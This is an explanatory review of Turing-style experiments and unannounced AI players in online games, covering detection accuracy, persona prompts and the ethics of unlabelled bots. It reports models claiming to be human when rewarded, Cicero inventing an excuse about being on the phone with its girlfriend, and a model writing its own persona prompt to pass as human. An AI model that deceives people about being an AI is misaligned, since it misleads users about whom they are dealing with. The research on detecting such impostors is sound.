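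Overall, players were right 68% of the time. That implies that roughly 60% of their partners were human, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time. Players had little evidence to judge by, because they took strict turns and had limits on the length of each message and the time to write it. The designers also gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and some bots left mid-game. The bots ran on language models from early 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

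### The three-party test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used a stricter design in a study published in the journal PNAS in 2026. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each of 284 participants completed eight five-minute rounds, as either an interrogator or a witness. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses at once on a split screen, one human and one AI, and had to say which was human.

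Because exactly one witness is human, an interrogator can't just suspect everybody or nobody. The main measure is the machine's win rate, the share of rounds in which the interrogator picks it as the human. A machine that wrote exactly as people do would win half the time.

The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules to turn a person's words back into questions. Jones and Bergen tested two of the four systems both with and without a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person. The win rates come from Bradley (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, and from PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

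| AI system | Win rate without a persona | Win rate with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 23% | – |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |

The persona was a young, nerdy introvert who spends a lot of time online. According to InternetUA's *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* (2026), the models used internet slang, wrote short unfinished sentences and avoided elaborate phrasing. This style doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s.

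GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that interrogators picked the real person only 27% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the model from the human witnesses, they would have been right half the time. They were therefore responding to a real difference but misinterpreting it, because the persona matched their idea of a person better than the actual people did.

Jones and Bergen then extended the chats to fifteen minutes, with 205 new participants. GPT-5, also given a persona, won 59% of its rounds, PsyPost reports. GPT-4.5 had won 73%, but the extra ten minutes may not explain the difference, because the model had also changed. Bergen commented that the models could appear human but perhaps lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A person had to write the persona for them. A later experiment in Finland showed that models could overcome this limitation.

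### DoppelBot: pupils against their own doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors*, published in August 2026, describes a game called DoppelBot. Middle-school pupils at a summer camp played it in groups of three, sitting in one room but communicating only by chat. Each pupil had an AI double that claimed to be that pupil, so the chat had six players, all with code names such as Tiger or Fox. Every round began with a question, such as which superpower they would choose. After 100 seconds of chat, the pupils voted, and a player with a majority of the votes was out. The pupils won if they removed all three bots within three rounds.

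Each double worked in three steps, all using the language model GPT-4o mini:

- Whenever a new message appeared, the model read the whole conversation and decided whether to reply, giving a reason such as "a player just accused me".
- If it decided to reply, it wrote a plain answer of one to ten words that suited the pupil's name, hobbies and favourite animal.
- It then rewrote the answer in the pupil's style, using the messages the pupil had already sent. "No, I am the real Carlos" might become "nah fam its me fr fr".

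On the second day, the pupils first filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the bots used the answers. The bots now wrote more like the pupils they imitated, according to four measures of similarity. Even so, the share of votes that went to bots rose from 79.3% to 86.7%.

In a full game, a pupil sees five other players, three of them bots, so a random vote is right 60% of the time. Pupils can beat that without being able to tell people from bots in general, because each pupil has a bot pretending to be them. Suppose that each pupil votes for their own double while it is still in the game and otherwise guesses, and that the group removes one bot per round. In the first round, every vote is right. In the second, one pupil has to guess among four players, two of them bots, so 83% of votes are right on average. In the third, two pupils have to guess among three players,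 one of them a bot, so 56% are right on average. The average over the three rounds is 80%, about what the pupils scored on the first day.

Real games were more complicated than this calculation. If all three pupils vote for their own doubles, the vote is tied and nobody goes out, so somebody has to persuade the others. But the calculation still shows that the first day's score is weak evidence that pupils could recognize one another's doubles. The second day's score is somewhat better evidence.

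The improvement is uncertain. If the pupils had not improved, a gain at least that large would still appear about one time in ten (p = .10). A second analysis, of 215 individual votes, found a statistically significant improvement on the second day and found that pupils voted more accurately as a game went on. However, pupils discussed their votes and often followed one another, so the 215 votes contain less information than 215 independent judgments would. Two researchers who read the full transcripts without time pressure scored about 92% on both days, which suggests that the bots had not become easier to spot.

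The pupils' methods changed more clearly than their scores. On the first day they looked for odd wording. One noticed a bot saying "hey fam", an expression the pupil had not heard in about three years. Others suspected good grammar and voted out classmates who wrote carefully. By the second day they were asking things a bot could not know, such as "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Messages of this kind rose from 3% to 15% of the total, and messages coordinating votes from 13% to 24%, while random chatter fell from 38% to 9%. One pupil told the others not to answer questions, so that any player who did would look suspicious. Another asked a bot how many people were in the chat. It answered six, but every pupil knew only three were people.

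GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model and about two years old when the paper appeared. Pupils complained that it repeated itself, could not accuse anyone and answered the opening question before anybody else. Its messages averaged 33 characters, compared with 9 for theirs. A stronger model would probably avoid most of these mistakes, so the 86.7% is weak evidence of how pupils would do against a current one. The question about the wall would still be difficult for any bot without a camera, although it could guess "white" or wait and copy somebody else's answer.

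### Group chats, unlimited time and recorded voices

Human or Not and the three-party test kept judges apart, whereas DoppelBot let them work together. *The Turing Game*, by Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, appeared in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers published by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). It puts a smaller group, two people and one chatbot, in a shared chat, where each person tries to work out which of the other two is human. The two people can help each other, but each must first decide whom to trust, and the chatbot can read everything they write.

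The Turing Hotel, by Di Maio and colleagues, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It put 17 people and 19 AI agents into rooms of four for three-minute chats, under the names A, B, C and D. Nobody knew how many of the four were human. Afterwards every participant, human or AI, named the players they thought were people. The human judges scored 72%.

How good that result is depends on how the study counted correct answers. According to the text, an answer was right only if it named all the humans and nobody else, so a random answer would be right one time in eight. The caption to the results instead describes ordinary accuracy, with each player judged separately, and the other figures fit this better. The judges recognized 66% of the people, and half of the players they called human were human. If these figures count single verdicts, about 28% of the players being judged were human,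 and calling everyone a bot would also have scored 72%. The judges still had some skill on this reading, since they identified about 75% of the bots and mistook 34% of the people for bots.

The bots talked far too much, which made them easy to notice. People wrote about five words per message, while the bots wrote more than three times as many words per message and sent about three and a half times as many messages. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the bots. All four models behind the bots were small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware. Of the 17 people, 13 worked or studied in computing.

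In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran an experiment in Finland with no time limit. They expected Finnish judges to do well because language models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. Each judge sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw both answers at the same time. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and judges asked about five questions on average.

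In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This is what guessing would produce, though with so few judges the true accuracy could be as high as 68%. The model had also written its own persona prompt, so by 2026 a model could work out how to seem human without being told how. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations, everyday expressions and the habits of somebody typing quickly on a phone.

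The judges' reasons help to explain the result. In 23 cases a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Only 2 of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. For example, one judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The person recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen, in tidy sentences. The model left out a comma and used a casual verb form, and the judge took the model for the person. Judges did slightly better than chance when they asked about memories and feelings. They did best with questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models, but they used these only 24 times, too few for a firm conclusion.

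The design favoured the model because the experimenters told it to match the length of the human's answer, which it could not have known in an ordinary chat. This removed differences in length, an obvious cue in DoppelBot and the Turing Hotel.

The judges in *Human or Machine?* had the least freedom because they could only listen to recordings, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. The nine voice systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time. Real people passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems made sense and remembered what the other speaker had said, but their rhythm was too regular, they rarely said "um", and they agreed and apologized too readily.

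Voice was therefore a better source of evidence than text, even for judges who could not ask anything. They might have done better if the researchers had not evened out the pauses and discarded many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not yet imitate. A player in a live voice chat can interrupt and hear how the other speaker copes. However, the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and their weaknesses were mostly in delivery, which developers can improve.

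The table compares the conditions in these experiments. The results use different measures, so they do not form a ranking.

| Experiment | Could judges ask questions? | Could they talk to other judges? | Shared setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Not | Yes | No | None | 2 minutes | Caught 60% of bots, wrongly flagged 27% of people |
| Three-party test | Yes | No | Some attended the same university | 5 minutes | Right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona |
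| DoppelBot | Yes | Yes, in front of the bots | Same room | 100 seconds a round | 79.3% of votes right, then 86.7% |
| Turing Hotel | Yes | Yes, without knowing who they were | None | 3 minutes | 72% accuracy |
| Finnish study | Yes | No | Country and language | No limit | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Speech study | No | No | None | Recordings of up to about a minute | 73% of verdicts right |

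### Whether language models judge better than people

If people are poor judges of chat, a game company might use software instead. Hager and colleagues tested this with 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment. Each pair contained one conversation with a person and one with an AI system, and the software had to identify which was which. The original human interrogators were right on 55% of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 78%, and GPT-5.5 on 76%. The best result, 89%, came from GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates how likely a language model would be to produce a given text.

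The persona prompt that fooled people also fooled the language models. With the persona, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, and people's fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, which supports the idea that plenty of evidence remained and the interrogators misread it. However, GPTZero recognized ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's sentences do not resemble a language model's. Both leading language models recognized ELIZA every time.

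The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. They had to think of questions and hold two conversations within five minutes, whereas the software processed the finished transcripts. The best models were also newer than the bots they were judging, and may have been trained on similar text. Judging pairs is easier than judging a single stranger, because the judge knows that one of the two is human. When GPTZero judged conversations one at a time, its accuracy was 77%, which is closer to what a game company could expect.

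In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) studied why people miss evidence that software finds. They collected answers by people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories, and showed the answers in pairs to more than 3,800 people. They measured these judges' skill by d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as the judge gets better.

When people had to find the AI-written answer, their d′ was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. GPT-4 was a worse judge than people. When it had to find the human answer, it scored below chance because it took long answers for human ones. GPT-5 was a much better judge than people, with a d′ of about 2.

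A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time. So people failed because they did not use the evidence in the answers. Against GPT-5, people asked to pick the human answer from a pair had a d′ of only 0.27, much lower than people asked to pick the AI answer. A player may therefore do better by looking for the bot than by looking for the human. However, these were short written answers, and nobody could ask a follow-up question.

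In other tests, language models were worse judges than people, often because they called almost everyone human. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The original study is probably one by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff in *Scientific Reports*. Mainz University's announcement of that study, *Chatbots with personality?*, also mentions seven models and reports that people were the more reliable judges. If it is the same study, the judges read self-descriptions by people and chatbots and had no live conversation. Several of the models, such as ChatGPT-3.5, Phi-3 and Orca 2, were old or small by 2026.

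The same bias appears in the Turing Hotel, where the AI agents could ask questions. They scored 47% and named too many players as human. When *Detecting AI Impostors* had three language models judge the DoppelBot transcripts, the best one scored 0.684 on F1, a measure that combines how many humans a judge finds with how many of its "human" verdicts are right. Calling everyone human would have scored 0.651. The paper compares the best model's score with the pupils' 86.7%, but the two are not comparable because the pupils' figure is the share of votes that went to bots.

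In the speech study, people were right 73% of the time, and the best of nine general-purpose models was right 63% of the time. Two-thirds of the test recordings contained a machine or a synthetic voice, so always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, higher than any of the nine models. GPT-4o's audio version recognized 96% of the real human conversations but only 27% of those with a voice system.

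The same study then trained one of these models for the task. The model first learned from human ratings to score each recording on 18 qualities, including rhythm, hesitation and emotional tone. A simple formula then combined the scores into a verdict, which was right 96% of the time. Training the same model directly on the answers had raised its accuracy only to 57%, so most of the improvement came from learning to score these qualities.

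The results conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy depends on the model. Older and smaller models judge poorly, while the strongest models of 2026 outperform people on written transcripts. Special training can also help a great deal. The models' advantage over people is smallest against bots told to sound like an ordinary person, which is where a game company would need it most.

### What helps a judge, and which cues have expired

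*Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that gives the clearest comparison between reading a conversation and taking part in one. People who read finished conversations recognized 66% of the human side's messages but only 47% of the AI's. In a smaller test, judges used a phone app to put their own questions about family, feelings and personal experience to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they were right in all ten conversations. The model's refusal to answer some questions helped them identify it, as did its typing speed and message length.

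Ten conversations with an old model are not much evidence. In a further 188 tests, the researchers used Llama 3 70B with its safety restrictions switched off, and the score was no longer perfect. Refusals therefore help to identify a bot only if its owner has not removed them.

**Asking directly** whether the other player is a bot is no better. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, tested eight leading language models. All eight hid that they were AI when an operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without that instruction if the task rewarded it. An admission is therefore good evidence of a bot, unless the player is joking, but a denial is almost no evidence of a human.

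**Slang, missing punctuation and casual grammar** are now the least reliable signs of a person. They may still help against a model that has no instructions about style, since GPT-5 made fewer typing errors than people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. But a single paragraph of instructions can reverse the cue, as it did in Finland, and anyone who wants a bot to pass as human will include one. Good grammar is equally weak evidence of a bot, and treating it as suspicious leads to false accusations against people who write carefully.

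**Pace** has remained a useful clue for longer. Bots in several of these experiments replied too quickly, wrote too much or answered every message. A programmer can slow a bot down and shorten its replies, but the bot must also predict when a person would stay silent, which is harder in a group than in a two-person chat.

More **time** has not reliably helped judges. The Finnish judges could take as long as they wanted and did no better than chance, and Hager and colleagues found that longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge. Extra time helps a judge who knows what to ask. The pupils in DoppelBot learned what to ask partly because the game showed them after each match who had been a bot, which online games seldom do.

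The evidence is mixed on whether general experience with AI helps people recognize it. In the speech study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In the three-party test, however, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. Experience may help more with voices than with text because the voices still had faults that were easy to hear.

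**Shared knowledge** is the most promising cue, because an AI cannot acquire it by changing its writing style. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a language model used climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear. But *Detecting AI Impostors* cites an experiment in which models imitated particular people, whose close friends and relatives failed to identify the AI 44% of the time.

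Online players also have fewer useful questions to ask than the pupils did. Asking about the colour of a wall inside the game is a poor test, because a bot connected to the game may be able to read it from the game's data. Questions about things outside the game are more useful, but strangers who have just met there may have nothing outside it in common.

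## AI players placed unannounced in ordinary games

A few research groups have entered AI systems into ordinary online games, where nobody had asked the players to look for bots. Game companies do the same on a much larger scale.

### Research systems among ordinary players

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an account called Magister, later renamed Master, played fast games on two Asian Go servers against many of the world's best professionals. It won 60 games and lost none. The account belonged to DeepMind, which was testing a new version of AlphaGo without telling its opponents.

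Many players suspected within days that Master was a program. It played game after game with hardly a break, and the professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person who could beat it. DeepMind confirmed the account's identity on the last day. Master's 60 straight wins alone were strong evidence, because even a person who won 90% of games at that level would have only about one chance in 550 of such a streak. A professional who had played Master once and knew nothing of its other games would have had much less evidence.

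DeepMind took more care over consent with AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. In July 2019 the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder, the public ranking that matches players of similar strength. Only players who opted in could face it, so they had some warning, unlike AlphaGo's opponents, but they were not told which matches were against it. DeepMind also capped the rate of AlphaStar's actions and made it view the map through a camera as people do, which removed some obvious signs that it was a machine. The results, published in October, ranked AlphaStar above 99.8% of active players.

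Some players nevertheless picked out accounts they believed to be AlphaStar. In replays, they noticed that these accounts did not use control groups, the keyboard shortcuts experienced players use to select their units. An opponent cannot see this during a match.

Meta's AI Cicero joined an online league for *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Between August and October 2022, it played 40 games against 82 people over about 72 hours and sent 5,277 messages. The site told users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included bots, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that their games included one. Meta revealed Cicero's identity after the research ended.

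No message during the games showed that a player thought Cicero was an AI system. One player raised the suspicion in a chat after a game, but it did not spread. This is impressive, since each opponent met Cicero about three times on average. Players had five minutes per turn and a great deal to arrange, so they mostly talked about the game, which helped Cicero avoid detection. When Cicero went offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. However, Meta's evidence is mostly the absence of accusations, and a player who suspected an ally of being a bot had little reason to say so in the middle of a negotiation.

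*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people played *Avalon* with AI agents. In the game, four Good players try to complete quests while two Evil players secretly sabotage them. Three copies of an agent and one person played as Good, and two people played as Evil. The 44 participants did not know the purpose of the study or that any of the players were AI. Each played one game with GRAIL, the researchers' own agent, and one with agents that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. GRAIL combines a language model, which reads and writes the chat, with a statistical model that estimates how likely each player is to be Evil.

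Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants also rated GRAIL's suggestions as more helpful than those of the human Good players. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that people easily detected teams of copies of the same agent because its messages were repetitive. They presumably mean that people recognized the agents as software, since Evil players in *Avalon* know from the start who is Good.

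GRAIL could thus give better advice than a person but still stand out when three copies of it were talking at once. Cicero avoided this problem because it had only one seat in each game. Game companies usually face it because they fill matches with many bots of the same design.

### Bots in PUBG: Battlegrounds

*PUBG: Battlegrounds* is a battle royale, a shooter in which up to 100 players land on a map, search for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. In 2020 its developer, PUBG Corporation, began adding bots to ordinary matches, first on consoles and then on PC. The company announced the change but did not label the bots during play. Its lead project manager, Joon H. Choi, explained in a letter quoted by The Loadout that veterans kept improving and that more and more newcomers were being eliminated early without a kill. The bots would appear in low-rated players' matches but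 not in the new ranked mode.

DBLTAP's *PUBG Corp Responds to Feedback About Bot-filled Matchmaking in Console Games* reports that after the launch, console players found themselves in matches where 80% of the players were bots. PUBG Corp told them this was "not the intention" and blamed the way its skill-based matchmaking interacted with the setting that controls how many bots each match receives. Blazewicz's *PUBG Players Outraged by Introduction of Bots* reports that when the bots reached the PC test servers, players accused the developers of using them to hide a shrinking audience. A staff member had already said that the bots would stay but that a competitive mode would soon give players a choice, in a discussion transcribed in PUBG Lookup's *PUBG responds to BOTS. Brian Corrigan's discussion on Discord*.

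Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu studied the effects in *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (*Information Systems Research*, 2026). They followed 3,798 PC players from 2 December 2019 to 3 August 2020. Players in the treatment group played only matches with bots from their first such match onward, while the control group played only human matches after the change. Using difference-in-differences, Yang and colleagues measured how each treated player's weekly play changed after the first bot match and subtracted the change among control players in the same weeks. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic lockdowns of spring 2020.

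Players who met bots spent 49.3% more time in the game each week and 27.7% more time playing with friends, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). The universities publicized these figures, but *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* contains two other estimates of the same effects that differ from them in size.

| Weekly outcome | Headline estimate | Gain in raw units | Poisson estimate |
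|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | +16.7% | +0.25 matches | +78% |
| Playing time | +49.3% | +2.5 minutes | – |
| Matches with friends | +8.8% | +0.13 matches | +83% |
| Time with friends | +27.7% | +1.45 minutes | – |

The main estimates use logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so Yang and colleagues added one to every value to keep the weeks in which someone did not play. This makes the results depend on the unit of measurement. A rise from zero to 20 minutes is an increase of 3.0 if time is measured in minutes, but 0.29 if it is measured in hours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendices that such results are unreliable as percentages, and they add a Poisson model, which handles zeros properly, for the number of matches.

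The raw gain is small because players in the sample played very little. Judging by the averages Yang and colleagues used to match the two groups, weekly playing time appears to have been about three minutes for players who met bots and a little over two for the others. An extra 2.5 minutes a week would then be a gain of roughly 80%, so "about 50% more playing time" may understate the relative increase.

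A bigger problem is how players entered the treatment group. Nobody can meet a bot without playing, so the first treated week always includes at least one match, while many earlier weeks had none. This difference alone produces a jump, which is clear in the share of matches played with friends. That share rose by 33 percentage points in the week of the first bot match but was only 8 to 11 points above its earlier level in the next eight weeks. People who were returning to the game or played often also had more chances to meet a bot than people who were gradually quitting.

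Yang and colleagues checked for this kind of bias. They found that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, that players' past behaviour did not consistently predict who would enter a bot match or when, and that the effects remained when they compared only players with similar histories. These checks make it more likely that at least part of the effect is real. But they rely on what players did before meeting bots, so they could miss a difference in how keen players were at the moment they met them. Yang and colleagues also calculate in the appendices that a hidden factor that nearly doubled the odds of entering a bot match could be enough to explain the result for playing time. Randomly assigning players to bot matches would have avoided this problem.

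The social effect is even less certain. George Mason University describes it as separate from the increase in playing time because the share of play with friends also rose. However, the analysis of that share includes every week for every player, and weeks without a match probably counted as zero. If so, a player who played in more weeks, with the same friends as before, would also show a rise.

### Confidence as an explanation

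Yang and colleagues attribute the effects to confidence. In their account, a beginner who eliminates an opponent takes it as a sign of improvement, keeps playing, and feels useful enough to join friends. The effects were stronger for novices, which fits this explanation. In the appendices, players are split at the median number of opponents eliminated per match, and the main method gives an increase in playing time of about 55% for the weaker half and 42% for the stronger half.

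The gain among the stronger half of players is surprisingly large, since they did not need easier opponents. Yang suggests that good players benefit because novices who stay long enough to improve become worthy opponents. That would take time, though, and the data end about three months after bots reached the PC version. If keen players were more likely to enter the treatment group, both halves would show a gain from the start.

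The study also measured confidence indirectly, by the average distance from which a player eliminated opponents, and responsibility toward the team by the number of assists. Longer shots could reflect easier targets instead of growing confidence, because hitting someone from far away takes less skill when the target stands in the open, as many accounts describe these bots doing.

Two simpler explanations remain. Matches with bots were about a fifth shorter, which made it easier to fit in another one, but this cannot explain an increase in total time. Bots might also have shortened the wait for a match. Yang and colleagues found no significant change in waiting times, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 40%. Better evidence against this explanation is that *PUBG* averaged at least 190,000 players online at once, more than enough to fill its matches.

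### How recognizable the bots were

The confidence explanation assumes that players could not easily tell the bots from people, because beating a known bot would not have felt like much of an achievement. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* describes the bots as slightly worse than the average human player and impossible to tell from people during a match.

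The study's data suggest that they were much worse. The bots eliminated opponents from an average distance of 2.7 metres, and 92.5% of the players in the sample had a longer average. Around the time of their PC launch, the bots could not jump or throw grenades, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *PUBG's new ranked mode is now live for ladder climbing enthusiasts*. According to GGRecon's *PUBG is infected with bots*, they circle a house where somebody is hiding but do not go in, and they walk straight into gunfire.

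*(User Research) AI designs in Battle royale games* (Liu, 2021), based on interviews with European and American players and an analysis of public opinion, similarly found that players easily recognized the bots in *PUBG* and *Fortnite*, another battle royale. Players said that *PUBG* bots ran back and forth aimlessly, sprinted against walls, shot badly and did not take cover even when nearly dead. *Fortnite* bots sometimes stared at the sky and rarely built anything, although building is central to that game.

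The ten players Yang and colleagues interviewed gave a different account. All had played at least ten matches with bots and ten without, and all said the bots were weaker than people. But one said, "Usually, I cannot tell AI players from human players," and another found it hard to identify the bots during play. Others had expected stupid opponents and were surprised that the bots seemed clever.

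The interviews took place years after the period under study, so these players may have been describing better bots than the ones in the data. The other accounts may instead overstate how easily players spot bots, because people who write about a game or take part in its research are probably more observant than the average novice. Nobody seems to have measured how often *PUBG* players correctly identify bots and how often they mistake humans for bots.

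The accounts can also all be true. A player who watches an opponent circle a house for half a minute has much more evidence than one who shoots a distant figure and moves on. Bad play is weak evidence of a bot when many human players in the match are beginners, so a player can be sure the bots are weak on average without knowing whether a particular weak opponent was one.

Players could also find out afterwards which opponents were bots by checking the match records, as one of the interviewed players did. Those who checked were uncertain only during the match, and they could learn which signs to trust.

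### Whether the effect depends on not knowing

Yang believes that it does, at least in part. She told George Mason University that a win may feel less valuable if people think an opponent is obviously artificial. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because none of its participants met labelled bots. The appendices also include a case for the opposite prediction. Players who cannot tell who was a bot might attribute every success to the bots, in which case unlabelled bots would weaken confidence.

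Some interviews suggest that knowing the opponents are bots does little harm. One player chose matches with bots after a run of defeats because it was "nice to score easy kills", and said this restored some confidence. Another preferred these matches when playing with friends, because they were relaxed and nobody had to worry about letting the team down. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that easy opponents can build confidence without any deception.

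Better bots do not necessarily make people play more. When an online racing game replaced its rule-based opponents with AI-powered ones, its players raced less and did worse, apparently because the competition had become more intense. The *PUBG* bots may have helped mainly because they were easy to beat.

A company could test whether hiding its bots keeps new players longer by labelling the bots for a random half of those players and not for the rest. If both groups stayed equally long, the benefit of the bots would come from their being easier opponents, and the company would lose nothing by labelling them. Controlled experiments on how beliefs about an opponent change enjoyment can only partly replace such a trial, because they rarely follow people for months.

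### Suspected bots in Marvel Rivals

*PUBG*'s developer told players that the game had bots. In December 2024, players of *Marvel Rivals*, a team shooter from the Chinese company NetEase, began to argue about whether it contained unannounced ones. Push Square reported the claims of a Reddit user who had spent a week testing Quickplay, the casual mode. According to this user, a player who lost two matches in a row was likely to be put on a team with three other people and two bots, against a team of six bots. This was supposedly meant to cheer up losing players so that they would stay and spend money. Push Square described the user's report as "fairly conspiratorial", and another outlet had asked NetEase for comment.

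The user's evidence came mostly from the opponents' profiles rather than how they played. The suspected accounts were all at level 1, and their profiles contained the words "restricted access" where human profiles had "limited access". A commenter added that bots did not appear in the list of recent players. A low level proves little in a game two weeks old, but a difference in wording that separates every suspected bot from every known human would be very strong evidence that the accounts were bots. It would not show that losing triggers bot matches, which would require counting them after both wins and losses, preferably for many players.

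Players have found similar traces in other games. In *Telling game bots apart from player bot*, a forum thread about Blizzard's card game *Hearthstone*, one player advises newcomers to check their list of recent opponents, because the company's own bots never appear there. PC Gamer's *Games that try to sneak bots into multiplayer matches are automatically trash* recounts that in 2021 a Reddit user collected names from more than 10,000 *Fortnite* matches and found dozens that bots used repeatedly, such as "BadDuck51". Such a name looks ordinary in a single match, but the repetition revealed the bots, as it did with GRAIL in *Avalon*.

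These methods are more reliable than judging by play, but they work only until NetEase notices them. The company could change a profile's wording much more easily than it could make a bot play like a person.

### Activision's application for talking bots

Most company bots are silent, which is one reason players suspect them. Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, has applied for a patent on a system that could let bots talk, as Müller reports in *„Du spielst wie ein Bot“* (2026). The system would analyse players' voice chat and match what they said with events such as kills, defeats and victories. A neural network could learn how people react to each kind of event and then generate speech, so a bot might jeer at a player it had just shot or celebrate a win.

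The application describes what such a system could do, but it does not show that Activision has built one or put it into a game. Companies patent many ideas they never use. According to Müller, the voice recordings could come from the game's own chat and from separate programs such as Discord and TeamSpeak. It is unclear how Activision would obtain consent for this. The application includes filters for offensive language, but players discussing it on Reddit doubted that the filters would catch everything.

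If Activision did release such bots, a short taunt would be much harder to judge than the minute-long recordings in *Human or Machine?*, where listeners usually recognized the artificial voices. A shouted insult has little rhythm or hesitation to examine, and real players often shout the same few phrases. Players could still test a suspected bot by asking it a question. A bot that reacts only to game events wouldn't answer, but many people also ignore questions from strangers.

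### The case for unlabelled bots

The practical argument for company bots is that matches need players. Liu points out that a game with 100 players per match needs 10,000 people online to run 100 matches at once. With fewer, players wait longer or keep meeting the same opponents. In a second article, *(User Research) Why bots are needed* (2021), Liu argues that *Fortnite* and *PUBG* really added bots because player numbers were falling, though their developers spoke of helping beginners. The waiting times in the *PUBG* study do little to support this for the PC version, but a smaller game, or a large one late at night, could easily run short of people.

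Bots also make the game easier for beginners. According to Liu, *Fortnite* filled a new player's first match with bots, which made a win almost certain. Players seem to accept this. In a Chinese survey that Liu cites, more than 70% accepted bots in a newcomer's first few matches, and only 9% rejected them altogether. The article gives no sample size, so these figures are only a rough guide. Western players in Liu's interviews generally accepted matches in which about 10% of the players were bots.

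These are arguments for having bots, and labelled bots would fill a match just as quickly. The case for leaving them unlabelled is narrower. If bots in a battle royale had labels above their heads, players would see where the easy kills were and hunt the bots before fighting each other. Beginners would also know at once when they had only beaten a machine. Liu quotes a player who was proud of some kills and sure that those particular opponents had been human. Liu thought they were certainly bots and concluded that they had served their purpose.

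### The case for labels

PC Gamer calls hidden bots "dishonest, patronizing, and worst of all, just awful game design", and argues that companies profit when people overestimate their own skill. Several Push Square readers made the same complaint about *Marvel Rivals*, which already had a separate mode for playing against AI. One pointed out that hidden bots make it harder to improve. A player who learns to beat opponents that never take cover will bring bad habits to matches against human opponents. Other readers did not mind bots in casual matches and welcomed the practice.

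Hidden bots also make it harder for players to trust that an opponent is human. If 80 of 100 opponents are bots, as in the early console matches of *PUBG*, the earlier judge who catches 60% of bots and wrongly flags 27% of humans would accept 32 bots and about 15 people as human. Fewer than a third of the opponents the judge accepted would actually be human. Players who know that such matches exist have reason to doubt every win, and beginners who play badly will be mistaken for bots.

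Labels for bots are much more useful when players can check them against a second sign that people cannot fake. *Battlefield 6* puts "(Bot)" after the names of its bots, but a player in the forum thread *How to be sure "player" is a bot?* wondered whether these were real people playing a joke. Another player replied that the scoreboard shows a connection delay only for people, so anybody who had added the word to their own name would be easy to spot.

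A company that doesn't label every bot can still tell players that bots exist, offer a mode without them, and identify them after the match. *PUBG* did all three, and Yang and colleagues found the increase in playing time under those conditions. Their study therefore gives a company no reason to hide that its game contains bots. At most, it supports leaving them unlabelled until the end of a match played for fun. A match with a cash prize is different because a player who loses to a hidden bot also loses money.

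## Hidden bots in cash games and the law on disclosure

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company, runs phone games such as *Solitaire Cash* and *Bingo Cash*, in which people pay to enter tournaments with cash prizes. From 2019 until at least November 2023, many of the entrants were bots run by the company. Papaya did not tell its players, and when they asked, it denied using bots. A competitor, Skillz, sued Papaya for false advertising in March 2024, and the case made public internal documents of a kind game companies rarely publish.

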